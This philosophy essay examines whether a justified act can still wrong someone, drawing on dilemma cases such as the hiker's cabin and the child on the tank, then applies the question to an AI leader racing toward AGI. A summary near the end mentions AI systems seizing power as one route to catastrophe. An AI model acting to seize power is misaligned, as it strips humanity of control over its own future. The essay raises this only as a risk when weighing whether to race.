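Utilitarians and Kantians deny that Vere could do wrong by making the right choice. Utilitarians hold that his basic responsibility is to produce as much good as possible, and Kantians that it is to act on principles that respect everyone's capacity to reason. Gowans argues that both theories eliminate moral conflict only by no longer treating persons as the direct objects of moral concern. Billy matters to a utilitarian because his happiness is part of the total, and to a Kantian because he is a rational being. So on either theory, once Vere has made the right choice, he has nothing left to answer for to Billy himself.

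A Kantian will object that respecting Billy's reason is a way of respecting Billy. That seems fair, and Hare would similarly say that he asks Vere to imagine being Billy. Gowans can reply that Kantians and Hare both take Billy into account when deciding what Vere should do, but that Billy could still have something to say to Vere after the decision. They disagree about whether he could, so the reply explains the disagreement better than it settles it.

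### What Craig owes the two women

One of Gowans's examples involves strangers. Craig gets separated from his friend Roberto on a hike and breaks his arm while looking for him. He reaches a picnic area on a dirt road, where two young women drive up with some beer. His appearance frightens them and they run back to their car. Craig thinks it may be days before anyone else comes, and Roberto has little experience in the woods. He grabs the keys and takes the car to get help.

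Lane agrees that Craig should take the car, and that it would be outrageous for Craig to say later that his duty to the women was overridden and he needn't worry about it. Gowans would say this is outrageous because Craig violated a responsibility to them that was still in force. Lane thinks Craig's mistake is failing to see that taking the car created a new obligation. On Lane's view, Craig did nothing wrong when he took the car, but he may have to do something for the women now because he harmed them.

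This is the best of Lane's objections. It accounts for the remainder without a second sense of "wrong" and keeps the principle that a right act is never wrong. Gowans could ask why taking the car creates an obligation *to the women* unless they already had a claim against his taking it. But Lane could grant that they had this claim and still deny that Craig did wrong by acting against it. So the case supports the view that a person may owe something after making the right choice, but it doesn't show that she must have done wrong.

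Lane also finds it strange to say that someone has an obligation and yet ought not to act on it. This is less strange than he suggests, since people say things like "I was obliged to be at the meeting, but I had to take my son to hospital" without confusing anyone. Lane admits that the oddity doesn't show Gowans is mistaken.

Lane's criticism of the paintings example is more successful. The investor who takes $100,000 also misses out on something, because she doesn't get the other $50,000. If we say that her gain includes what she gave up, while the Kandinsky doesn't include the Degas, we are assuming that the value of paintings can't be converted into a common value. And if you chose the Kandinsky over a promising work by a local artist, you would hardly feel any loss, although the Kandinsky doesn't contain that painting either. Lane suspects that people feel the loss of the Degas more because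 they aren't sure they chose correctly. He also doubts that we can compare two values without converting them into a common one. This requirement seems too strict, since people often judge that one friend needs them more than another without having a unit of need.

Finally, Lane imagines being stranded in Alaska with two dogs and having to eat one of them to survive. He would rightly feel terrible, but a theory of responsibilities to *persons* can't explain why. Gowans acknowledges that we also have responsibilities to animals but leaves them aside. The theory looks easy to extend to animals, because the dog is also a particular creature who trusted its owner.

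### Wrong whatever the alternatives

The leader's whole defence is that staying out would be worse. If this comparison removes everything wrong with racing, then there is no wrong for Stocker to count a second time and no violated responsibility for Gowans to identify. Both accounts need a kind of wrongness that doesn't depend on the alternatives.

Frick, in *Dilemmas, Luck, and the Two Faces of Morality*, explains this with a harsher version of Walzer's example. A terrorist has hidden a nuclear bomb in Boston that will kill 500,000 people in ten minutes, and he will reveal its location only if an official tortures the terrorist's five-year-old daughter in front of him. If the official could trick the terrorist into talking, torturing the girl would plainly be wrong. Many people think it is no longer wrong if he can't, although her suffering would be the same. They hold a *comparative* view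 of wrongness, on which whether an act is wrong depends partly on what else the agent could have done. On a *non-comparative* view, some acts are wrong because of what they are, and the official can know that torturing the girl is one of them without considering his other options.

On the non-comparative view, torturing the girl is wrong whatever the alternative, but letting half a million people die when one could save them may also be wrong whatever the alternative. If so, the official has no permissible option, and the view faces all the arguments against genuine dilemmas. Gowans can't accept this, because he holds that deliberation always leaves the agent something she may do. He therefore has to use a comparative standard for the final verdict and a non-comparative one for violated responsibilities. Stocker's "ought" that nobody can fulfil also has to stay out of the final verdict.

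Frick makes the same division without using "wrong" in two senses. He thinks that whether someone *acts wrongly* depends on the alternatives, but that whether she *wrongs a person* sometimes doesn't. Suppose you push a large man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, saving just enough people to make this permissible. Frick thinks it would be grotesque to say you needn't ask the man's relatives for forgiveness. On his view, you acted permissibly but still wronged the man, because he was entitled to refuse such a sacrifice. This is close to Gowans's remainders thesis and has the advantage of not calling a right act wrong. Nielsen would still reject it, because he denies that there is anything to feel guilty about.

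Both versions need a limit, because if the alternatives never mattered, people would wrong someone almost every time they had to disappoint one person to help another. Frick says you would wrong him if you made him lose his little finger to save someone else's, but not if you did it to save a hundred lives. He thinks the alternatives stop mattering only in extreme cases, such as some killings and tortures, because nobody can be required to agree to these. Stocker has more trouble setting a limit because he presents dirty hands as a special case of ordinary conflict. He needs to explain why the father in de Wijze's example, who missed the trip to the park, did something regrettable but not wrong.

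Racing doesn't fit the non-comparative view as neatly as torture does. The girl suffers the same torture whatever else the official could have done. But the leader lowers the total danger by racing, so anyone who says she endangers people has to describe her act more narrowly, as building machines that may kill them. That description holds whatever her alternatives were, but they do seem relevant to whether the risk was reasonable, and it is less obvious that a reasonable risk wrongs anybody.

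### Billions of strangers

Stocker's account applies whether or not the leader knows the people she endangers. If exposing people to dangerous machines is a bad feature of racing, it is bad for strangers as well as friends, and it counts again after the decision. Because the account requires only that her choice have a bad feature, it extends to her easily, but it doesn't explain why the people near her machines have a complaint against *her*.

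Gowans explains this better for Billy or a friend than for strangers. He thinks we first understand responsibilities through people we are close to, then extend them to strangers by analogy. We know that something about a stranger is unique, even though we can't know what it is. In his example, a malnourished child deserves food simply because she is a valuable creature who needs it. Lane points out that Gowans doesn't say who has the responsibility to feed her, only that it depends on various factors.

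That gap matters less for the leader. Thousands of people could feed the child, so somebody has to say whose job it is. But the danger from the leader's machines comes from her company, so if the people near them have a claim not to be endangered, it is obvious whom they should complain to. Similarly, Craig owed something to two women he had never met, because he was the one who took their car.

But Craig had the women in front of him. The leader will never meet most of the people she endangers, and if no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to say which of them she would have killed. Lane reports that Gowans wants responsibilities to survive a conflict partly because dropping one would weaken the relationship and fail to affirm the other person's value. The leader, however, has hardly any relationship with a farmer on another continent. Frick offers a replacement from T. M. Scanlon,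 who thinks that all moral agents stand in a basic moral relationship that calls for goodwill even towards strangers. Gowans could add this to his theory and say that the leader has damaged her relationship with the farmer. Otherwise, the part of his theory that explains Vere and Billy so well explains very little about her case.

Gowans's thesis is about people who do wrong whatever they choose, so it applies to the leader only if she has one responsibility that racing would violate and another that staying out would violate. Her responsibility not to endanger strangers with her own machines seems clearer than any responsibility to protect them from her rivals' machines. If she has only the first, she can stay out without violating a responsibility to anyone, and so without wronging anyone. She would still be doing what, all things considered, she ought not to do, because two more worlds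 in every hundred would end badly.

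## What can be owed after a justified harm

Even if Stocker and Gowans are mistaken and the leader wrongs nobody by racing, she may still owe something to the people she endangers. Anyone who accepts the consistency objection has to deny this, because its last step, from "not wrong" to "nothing owed", relies on the premise that only wrongdoing leaves guilt or a debt.

The premise combines a claim about guilt with a claim about debts. The claim about guilt is fairly plausible, because guilt normally includes the belief that one has done wrong. The claim about debts is false as it stands. A woman who borrows money from her sister has to pay it back, and a man whose neighbour looked after his children for a week owes her thanks and probably a favour, though neither has done anything wrong. A defender of the objection presumably means the narrower claim that a person who *harms* someone has to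 make it good only if the harm was wrongful. This isn't true by definition, and several well-known cases count against it.

### A promise, a cabin and a dock

W. D. Ross describes the mildest case in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He imagines breaking a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose so that he can help the victims of a serious accident. He thinks this would be justified, but that the duty to keep a promise doesn't vanish when a weightier duty overrides it. In his view, a person who breaks a promise for such a reason has done nothing wrong, but still feels compunction, though "not indeed shame or repentance", and has a duty "to make up somehow to the promisee".

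This duty has no obvious place on Ross's list, where he bases duties of reparation on a "previous wrongful act", because breaking the promise wasn't wrongful. Later in the chapter, he drops the word "wrongful" and says that these duties arise from injuring other people, which fits his example better. Coady (2018), in *Notes to The Problem of Dirty Hands*, reads him more cautiously, as allowing that we may sometimes have a further duty of this kind.

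The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1977) gives a case with more at stake in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A hiker in high mountains is caught in a sudden blizzard that threatens her life. She finds a cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter. She smashes a window and huddles in a corner for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his wooden furniture to keep warm. Hardly anyone thinks she should have frozen outside, but Feinberg expects almost everyone to agree that she owes the owner compensation for the food, the window and the furniture.

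Feinberg insists that the hiker owes the cabin's owner compensation, not charity. If the owner had no right against the break-in, she might feel sorry for him and send him some money, but she could hardly have a duty to compensate him. Feinberg compares her to someone who has to repay a debt or return something she borrowed. He concludes that the owner did have a right and that the hiker was justified in acting against it.

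In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota decided a real dispute of much the same kind. By the time the steamship Reynolds finished unloading at a dock in Duluth one November night in 1905, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour and was still rising. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied to the dock rather than let it drift, and replaced each rope as it wore through or broke, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 in damage.

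The judges agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship and that leaving the dock would have been highly imprudent. They made the shipowner pay anyway, because the crew had deliberately "preserved the ship at the expense of the dock". If the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had hit another dock, the shipowner would have owed nothing. The judges gave the example of a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can. If the crew had taken a valuable cable lying on the dock, nobody would have denied that its owner could recover its value.

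Judge Lewis's dissent came close to stating the premise that the consistency objection needs. He argued that a captain who takes due care is not at fault, so the damage was an inevitable accident. He also asked why the thicker ropes should matter, since on the majority's reasoning the shipowner would apparently have owed nothing if the crew had used them from the start. This is a fair criticism of the majority's distinction. But Lewis relied partly on the fact that a dock owner who contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms, and Feinberg's cabin owner never agreed to anything.

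A court's ruling doesn't settle the moral question, because judges have to decide who bears a loss and may choose the shipowner for reasons of policy. The starving man is a better example, because he has a moral debt whether or not anyone could sue him.

### When making up is only decency

Someone might object that we often do things for people we have disappointed without owing them anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas gives an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. A coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team instead of Belinda will probably still talk to Belinda, encourage her and give her some tips. Belinda had no claim to the place, so there was no moral conflict, and this kind of "making up" is just basic decency.

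McConnell explains Ross's promise in a similar way. The person who broke it did no wrong, but explaining himself or making it up to his friend promotes important moral values. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why he should do these things for that friend in particular. He could promote the same values by being considerate to somebody else.

One way to tell a debt from a kindness is to ask whether the other person could demand or waive it. If the coach forgets to speak to Belinda, she may think him cold, but she can't say he owed it to her. The cabin owner can bill the hiker or waive the payment. Ross's friend is somewhere in between. She would sound petty if she asked for compensation, but she could reasonably insist on hearing why he never turned up.

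Blackburn's example of the coach therefore weakens any argument that infers "she must have acted against his right" directly from "she ought to do something for him". But the example doesn't show that the hiker is merely being decent when she pays, because people would accuse her of more than bad manners if she went home and never contacted the owner.

### Infringing a right without violating it

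Feinberg describes what the hiker did using a distinction from Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person *infringes* a right when she acts against it, and *violates* it when she does so wrongly. A burglar violates the cabin owner's property right, whereas the hiker only infringes it. Every right comes with a duty for someone else, so Feinberg accepts that a person can sometimes be justified in not doing her duty.

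The distinction also applies to killing. In one of Thomson's examples, a man who intends to kill you drives a tank at you, and he has tied a child to the front of it. You have nowhere to hide, but you have an antitank gun. Feinberg thinks self-defence presumably justifies firing, and that you would owe the driver's heirs nothing. But he thinks you would have a strong obligation "to set things straight somehow" with the child's parents. The driver's right to life may never have covered a case like this, but the child's did, because she was no more to blame for the attack than you were.

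On this account, infringing a right isn't wrong. Eggert goes further, holding that acting against a still-intact right is wrong even when permissible, and that the agent may owe the victim an apology as well as compensation. She calls such an act pro tanto wrong, meaning that it wrongs somebody, not only that there was a reason against it.

Thomson and Eggert would give the hiker the same advice during the storm, and both would expect her to pay for the damage. They differ over how she should regard what she did. Feinberg's hiker thanks the owner and says she regrets the damage, which seems about right for a window and some chairs. It would be grotesque to thank the parents of the dead child, and nearly as bad to pay them and say nothing else. Most people would want to apologise, which makes more sense if they had wronged somebody. So Eggert's description seems better for the worst harms,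 though Thomson's is enough for the cabin.

Eggert notes that Thomson treats a later duty to compensate as evidence of an earlier duty not to do the harm. Eggert thinks it may well be good evidence, but she doesn't rest her case on it, and Blackburn's coach example gives her good reason not to. Her main argument is still the one from the trolley case, that saving more people doesn't remove the victim's right.

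### Did the right ever cover the case?

*Specificationists* think that the hiker didn't infringe any right. In their view, the short statement "the owner has a right to his cabin" leaves out the exceptions, and a full statement would show that his right never applied to people who would otherwise freeze. Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, presents the issue as four claims that can't all be true:

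1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without his permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without his permission.
4. But it is permissible for the hiker to use it without his permission.

Shafer-Landau keeps the last claim but rejects the first, arguing instead for a narrower right that nothing can override. He complains that people who believe in justified infringement haven't said which claim they reject. But Feinberg says that one may justifiably fail to do one's duty, so he accepts that the hiker has the duty and denies that it makes her act impermissible.

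*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* (Spafford 2025) describes two ways the narrowing can work. The exception may be part of the right's content, so that the right forbids people to use the cabin only when their survival doesn't depend on it. Or the owner may have the right only on the condition that nobody's survival depends on the cabin, in which case the blizzard removes the right. Either way, he has no complaint about the window.

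This view is attractive because fully specified rights never conflict. Hillel Steiner calls such rights "compossible", meaning that everyone could respect all of them at once. John Oberdiek, another critic of the idea of justified infringement, writes in a passage Eggert quotes that "what is justifiable is not opposed to any right in any way". If this is correct, the victim of a harm with a lesser-evil justification had no right against that harm, so the justification doesn't outweigh any right.

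Thomson objected that such rights explain nothing. If we have to work out when killing is permissible before we can say what the right to life includes, we can't then cite the right to explain why a particular killing is permissible. Eggert similarly complains that specificationists turn rights into conclusions, when a right is supposed to be a reason not to do certain things to people. Shafer-Landau answers that the exceptions might be few and general enough that we could state the right in advance and apply it to new cases. He adds that every theory has to weigh competing considerations at some point, whether to settle what a right contains or when someone may override it. This seems a good reply to the charge that specificationists have a special problem about explanation, but it doesn't explain why the hiker should pay.

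The philosopher Phillip Montague uses another of Thomson's examples, in which you break into a stranger's freezer and take a steak because a starving bystander will die without it. If the stranger had no right to the steak in these circumstances, Montague sees no basis for regret or compensation, and no need even to explain or apologise. Shafer-Landau replies that the moral considerations in the stranger's favour can fall short of a right and still explain why there was something morally bad about taking the steak.

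Perhaps they can, but a loss does not by itself create a debt. The considerations would also have to explain why the hiker owes something to the stranger in particular, and why the stranger can demand it or let him off. Considerations that could explain all of this would look very much like the right that Shafer-Landau says the stranger doesn't have. A specificationist could instead say that the hiker has no debt, only a good reason to be generous. That is consistent, but it is hard to believe that someone who has burned another person's furniture owes them nothing.

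Gerald Gaus suggests a compromise in which, during the blizzard, the owner's right becomes a right that the hiker not use his cabin *without paying him*. A hiker who pays then infringes no right. Danny Frederick objects, in the guest post *Permissible Right-Infringement, Part 3* (2013), that this leaves out the connection between wronging a person and making amends. In his view, the hiker owes the owner because she wronged him, even though she was allowed to.

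Gaus's suggestion is reasonable for the cabin. If the hiker left enough cash to cover everything, the owner might well feel he had no further complaint. But it would be monstrous to say that the child on the tank had only a right not to be killed without payment. Frederick's objection is strongest where the harm takes something that nobody could have offered for sale.

### Who should pay?

It was easy to say who should pay in the hiker and shipowner cases because the person who caused the damage also gained from it. In the trolley case, one person turns the trolley and five others survive because of it. *Permissible Rights Infringements, Benefits, and Compensation* argues that people who benefit from a justified infringement have special duties to compensate the victim. *Compensating beneficiaries* agrees that the duty need not fall on whoever caused the harm. It also defends the claims of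 victims who are better off overall. If a rescuer breaks someone's leg while saving her life, she may still have a claim to compensation for the leg.

Spafford raises a more radical doubt. He rejects the compensation thesis, which says that a person who infringes a claim and thereby causes a loss acquires a duty, which nobody else has, to compensate for at least part of it. In one of his cases, a computer glitch sends you an email in someone's name giving you permission to do something, and when you do it, that person suffers a large loss. In another, a man's car breaks down near your house. You mistake him for his identical twin, a mass murderer on a killing spree whose face you have just seen on the news, and you knock him unconscious before he can ask for help. Spafford thinks that you have wronged both people but are not to blame, and that it seems unfair for you to bear the whole loss.

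These cases count against a fully general thesis, but in them you were mistaken about the facts, and Spafford thinks your act was blameless but not permissible. The hiker, by contrast, knew exactly what she was doing and whose property she was using, and it saved her life. Making her pay seems much less unfair. The Minnesota judges relied on a similar difference when they distinguished a ship that its crew deliberately holds against a dock from one that breaks loose.

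Spafford also argues that the thesis conflicts with a plausible form of *luck egalitarianism*, roughly the view that people shouldn't be worse off than others through sheer bad luck. A blizzard is nobody's fault, so a luck egalitarian might ask why the hiker alone should bear its costs. Perhaps everyone who walks in the mountains should contribute to a fund that compensates the owner. The hiker would still owe the owner an explanation for burning his chairs, because the money wouldn't provide one.

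A similar question arises for governments. The Minnesota judges noted that the state must compensate people whose property it takes out of public necessity. *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* asks whether the state should also compensate people for the loss of other rights, as when it silences a speaker because of a clear and present danger. The government may be justified, but the speaker has still lost the chance to exercise a constitutional right.

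### Paying because it does good

A consequentialist can agree that the hiker should pay, and can give sensible reasons. If people who shelter in cabins always pay, owners will keep leaving food in them instead of fitting stronger shutters. Having to pay also discourages hikers from breaking in when they are merely cold. On this view, compensation is due when paying it does good, whether or not the hiker acted wrongly.

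Paying because it does good differs from paying a debt when the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose the owner is so rich that he will never notice the missing chairs, nobody will find out who burned them, and the local mountain rescue team badly needs a new radio. A consequentialist who looks only at the results of this one payment should tell the hiker to buy the radio. But if she owes the owner a debt, she can't settle it by paying the rescue team, just as she couldn't repay a loan from her sister by giving the money to charity. The owner can also cancel a debt by telling her to forget it, whereas if the reason for paying is that it does good, his saying so matters only if it changes the results.

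Ross made a related point about promises. Suppose keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for a man you have promised nothing. Ross didn't think you should break the promise for one extra unit. He thought utilitarians treat our neighbours only as possible beneficiaries of our actions, when some are also our friends or creditors, and these relations affect what we owe them.

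Hare's answer is that at the intuitive level we should bring people up to compensate those they harm, without calculating whether the money could do more good elsewhere. A well brought-up hiker will therefore pay the owner and feel bad if she doesn't. This removes most of the practical difference, since few people are good at telling when nobody will find out. But Hare would still have to say that an archangel in the hiker's place should buy the radio, and that the owner would have no complaint against the archangel.

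Nielsen doesn't need to go even that far. His weak consequentialism allows for rights, so he can say that the hiker owes the owner for the furniture. He could still deny that a justified act is ever wrong and give up only the last step of the consistency objection. That would be a small concession, and he would no longer have to say that the owner has no claim.

### Harms that no payment makes good

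The parents of the child on the tank can't replace their daughter the way the cabin owner can replace a window. Feinberg says that you should set things straight with them "somehow", but it is hard to think what would count as doing so.

De Wijze used Lisa Tessman's idea of a non-negotiable requirement to explain why some justified acts leave a remainder and others don't. In *When the Heavens Fall*, Tessman (2023) says a requirement can be negotiable in two ways. The good achieved by breaking it may replace what was lost, so that nothing unique is missing. Or the loss may be one that people should expect to bear in an ordinary life, and the good it made possible compensates for it. Her example is breaking a trivial promise to give someone badly needed help. If neither condition holds, as when someone fails to protect a life in her care, the requirement may be non-negotiable. It then remains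 binding even if she could not have fulfilled it.

Tessman uses "compensation" to mean that the good the sacrifice achieved is enough to make the loss bearable, not that the victim is paid afterwards. Burnt chairs are presumably a loss that people should expect to bear now and then, and they matter little compared with somebody's life. So the requirement to stay out of the cabin looks negotiable, and the hiker hasn't failed morally by breaking it. Yet her debt is the clearest of all, and it includes the price of the window. In the child's case, Tessman would find a moral failure, but no sum of money would settle it. Her distinction helps identify the justified acts that are most plausibly wrong, but a person can owe money after other justified acts too.

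Tessman thinks consequentialists miss such failures because they treat every requirement as negotiable. They assume that whatever good overrides a requirement also replaces what was lost, so that five lives make up for one. This can look true to someone who asks only what ought to happen, but it looks false to someone who asks what she herself ought to do and has to imagine pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Tessman adds that people judge such acts unthinkable automatically, without first checking whether they have any alternative. This explains well why people feel bound by requirements they can't fulfil, though a critic will say it doesn't show that they are bound.

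But even if no payment would be enough, it doesn't follow that anyone was required to do the impossible. The person who fired the gun can at least go to the child's parents, tell them what happened and not act as though paying them had settled the matter. Eggert would add a duty to try to change the circumstances that made dirty hands necessary, since she regards them as an emergency measure. She mentions a British diplomat who resigned over the Iraq War because his job had come to require such sacrifices routinely.

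For a harm that everyone agrees was justified, the main positions are these:

| Position | Was the act wrong? | Does the agent owe the victim anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialists who judge only by results | No | Only when paying does good |
| Specificationists, such as Steiner and Shafer-Landau | No, and the victim had no right against it | Not because of a right, though other considerations may favour making amends |
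| Believers in justified infringement, such as Thomson and Feinberg | No, although it went against the victim's right | Yes, compensation |
| Defenders of dirty hands, such as Eggert and Tessman | Yes, even though it was justified | Often an apology or compensation, though for some harms nothing is enough |

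## Whom a justified AI race could wrong

The hiker can write to the cabin's owner, and whoever fired at the tank can visit the child's parents, but the leader has no particular person to contact. Racing exposes everyone alive to a danger that will most likely never harm them, and she thinks it makes them safer overall. It is not obvious which of them she could wrong, or how.

Suppose that if she races, six of the ten percentage points of risk come from her own systems and four from her rivals', and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people on Earth. The *expected* deaths are the number of people multiplied by the chance that they die, which is 960 million if she stays out and 800 million if she races. Racing therefore saves 160 million expected lives, but her own systems account for 480 million expected deaths if she races and none if she stays out.

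### 160 million saved, 480 million at her hands

A consequentialist judges her by the 160 million, and would reach the same verdict whether her systems accounted for one of the ten points or all of them. Someone who starts from rights looks at the 480 million, because a right not to be killed is a claim against each person who might do the killing. On that view she has to answer for the six points her own systems account for, and her rivals for the other four.

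Most people who believe in rights think we may infringe them to prevent a much greater harm. But it isn't clear that the harm the leader prevents by racing is much greater than the harm she causes. Racing cuts the danger her rivals pose from twelve percentage points to four, which saves 640 million expected lives, but her own machines take 480 million. Her choice is like turning a trolley away from four people and onto three. Many people who would turn it from five onto one might refuse this, and they could deny that she has a lesser-evil justification at all.

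The trolley may be an unfair comparison, though, because the totals don't show whether her machines would kill anyone who would otherwise have lived. If she stays out, twelve worlds in a hundred end badly. At one extreme, her systems cause disasters in six worlds that would otherwise have been fine, so racing saves eight of the twelve bad worlds and ruins six good ones. At the other extreme, her six disasters all happen in worlds that her rivals would have ruined anyway, so racing saves two worlds and makes none worse. The people her machines kill might still have a complaint, just as a poisoner still murders a man who would have died in a fire that night. But she could truthfully say that her decision left them no worse off. The real case is probably somewhere between these extremes, but nobody knows where.

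Talk of expected deaths can also mislead, because the leader isn't sacrificing a particular group of 480 million people. Either everyone dies or nobody does. Each person has a 6% chance of dying because of her machines and a 4% chance of dying because of her rivals', compared with a 12% chance without her. The man on the side track is worse off as soon as someone turns the trolley, whereas the leader improves everyone's prospects, at least as things stand when she decides. This seems to me her best answer to a believer in rights.

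A surgeon could give the same answer. Suppose a patient has a 12% chance of dying from a disease. An operation has a 6% chance of killing her and leaves a 4% chance that the disease will. Most people would agree to it. But if the patient is awake and competent and the surgeon operates without asking her, he wrongs her, even if she recovers. If she is unconscious, he may presume that she would agree. The leader's public is like the awake patient, but the leader can't ask 8 billion people for consent. She could ask some of their governments, and the less she tries to, the more she resembles the surgeon who operates without asking.

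### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

In this version of the case, there is a 90 percent chance that no catastrophe occurs and a 10 percent chance of one that leaves nobody to receive an apology. So if the leader ever owes anyone anything, she must owe it for the risk, whether or not the risk leads to harm.

Smith (2024) points out in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers think people have a right against risk as well as a right against harm. Smith begins with someone who plays Russian roulette on another person. If the hammer falls on an empty chamber, the victim is unhurt and may never find out, but few would deny that he has a complaint. With one bullet in six chambers, his chance of dying was about 17%. The leader's own six percentage points of risk are equivalent to one bullet in about seventeen chambers, and everybody is exposed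 to them.

One explanation is that being at risk is itself a kind of harm. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, calls this the Harm View and distinguishes two versions. In the first, a risk in itself makes a person's life go worse, by frustrating her preferences or setting back her interest in autonomy. In the second, it does so through its effects, such as fear. A farmer who has never heard of the leader's company isn't afraid of it, so he has no complaint under the second version. He may still have one under the first, if he prefers not to be in danger or has an interest in deciding which dangers to run.

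But the Harm View largely helps the leader. If being at risk is a harm, she reduces it by lowering the farmer's risk from 12% to 10%. The roulette player, by contrast, puts a safe man in danger. A closer comparison is a man who takes over from a more reckless gunman and lowers the victim's chance of being shot from 12% to 10%. The victim should be glad of the change. He could still object to having a gun pointed at him, but since the risk has fallen, he would be objecting to who is pointing it and why.

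A right against all risk would also forbid too much, since everyone who drives a car or lights a stove puts somebody in a little danger. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two ways that believers in the right can avoid this problem. They can say that only risks above a threshold violate the right, or that small risks infringe it permissibly and whoever imposes them owes compensation.

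A 6% chance of killing everyone would exceed any sensible threshold. But the threshold could apply either to the danger the leader creates or to the difference she makes, and if it applies to the difference, she imposes no risk, because she lowers the danger by two percentage points. The compensation view avoids this ambiguity if what people owe depends only on the risk their own activity creates. But then every driver owes something to every pedestrian, probably too little for anyone to collect, and the leader owes something to 8 billion people. The idea that people can owe compensation for a risk that harmed nobody isn't absurd. David McCarthy argued for it in 1996, according to *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*

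Smith thinks the solution lies in the nature of risk, not in the nature of rights, where philosophers have looked for it. He distinguishes risk as probability from risk as normalcy, which depends roughly on how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to happen. A loaded revolver can go off without anything strange happening, but when a careful driver hits a pedestrian, we expect to find that something went wrong, such as a failed brake. The distinction could be useful for AI because nobody can really measure the six points. The leader is more like the driver if a catastrophe would require several good safeguards to fail at once, and more like the gunman if her engineers don't know why their systems behave as they do and would not be very surprised by a disaster.

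Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that people have a right not to be exposed to risks of serious harm "without sufficient reasons", and that everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. If the lower total is a sufficient reason, racing infringes nobody's right. Bradley and Saad (2025) assume something similar in a footnote to *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They allow that taking "undue" moral risks can wrong people without harming them, and a justified risk presumably isn't undue.

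One complaint may remain even if the leader's reasons are sufficient. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* mentions Rahul Kumar's view that we wrong people when we don't treat them as having the standing to be owed a justification. The farmer could accept every number in the leader's calculation and still resent that she ran the risk on his behalf without a word to him or to anyone who represents him. That complaint doesn't depend on whether he is harmed or his risk went up. It also isn't really about racing, since a leader who explained herself properly could race without giving him grounds for it.

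### What she has to be right about

The puzzle about justified wrongs arises only if racing is the least bad choice. If the leader is mistaken, she has put everyone in more danger while believing that she was protecting them, and we don't need a theory of dirty hands to explain why that is wrong. At best she has an excuse, like the man in Spafford's example who knocked out an innocent motorist, mistaking him for a murderer whose face he had just seen on the news. A leader who told her staff to keep adjusting the model until it favoured racing would have a much weaker excuse.

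No single outcome can test her belief, so we have to judge it by the evidence she had when she chose and the evidence she could easily have looked for.

Since her own systems add six points of risk, racing helps only if it lowers the risk from her rivals' systems by more than six. She thinks it lowers that risk by two-thirds, from twelve points to four. If the rivals' risk fell by half, to six, the total would be 12%, the same as if she hadn't raced. If it fell by a third, to eight, the total would be 14%, and racing would add 160 million expected deaths instead of preventing that many.

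So her presence has to change what her rivals do, or what their systems can do to people. It isn't enough for her to be more careful than they are. She might reach the most powerful systems first and use them to protect everyone. She might also slow her rivals down by taking their customers, staff and chips, or discover safety methods that they adopt.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is a bad idea even for the racer. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. They focus mainly on the self-interest of countries, usually the United States, but they think the same arguments count against racing on moral grounds.

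They begin by setting out the case for racing as a game between two players, A and B. Then they change the payoffs to reflect their criticisms. The numbers matter only for their order:

| What happens | A's payoff in the case for racing | A's payoff after their criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Only A races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 |

The original game is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

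Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race because they think it could lead to catastrophe in several ways. AI systems might seize power, or whoever controls them might misuse them. A country that expects to lose the race might start a war to stop the winner. Many smaller disruptions might add up to a collapse, or people might gradually hand over power to machines until they can't take it back. Research into making AI do what its developers intend addresses only the first of these directly. The leader's care with her own systems would do little to reassure a foreign government afraid of being left behind.

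Speed also leaves less time for safety research. If racing makes progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

They lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not get a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. Competitors might stay close behind by copying, stealing or sabotaging the leading systems.

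They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but with their payoffs A never loses by racing and sometimes gains. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that A's racing makes B more likely to race. It might convince B that restraint is hopeless, or that B has to race to avoid being dominated. They warn that belief in the race could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

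They take no stand on what A should do if B is certain to race no matter what, because they think the condition is unrealistic. But the leader believes she is in this position. Her 12% assumes that her rivals will keep racing without her.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the assumptions of the people who favour it. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, other countries have a reason to attack the project before it is finished. If it could defeat the armies of great powers, it could also destroy the country that built it if that country lost control of it. And a new system would give such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when the risk of losing control is theoretically highest. This is a problem for a leader who hopes to get there first and use her lead to protect everyone,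 because the fast progress that would give her the lead would also make her own six points hard to keep down.

Katzke and Futerman think the result is a *trust dilemma*, not a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would rather have mutual restraint than win, and races only if it believes others will. So an agreement that let each side check on the other could be enough to stop the race.

### When every company reasons the same way

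Suppose three companies could keep the danger at 5% by all holding back. Each expects the other two to race, and correctly works out that if they do, joining them lowers the danger from 12% to 10%. So all three race, and everyone faces a 10% danger. Each company was right about what the others would do, but what they do depends on what they all believe.

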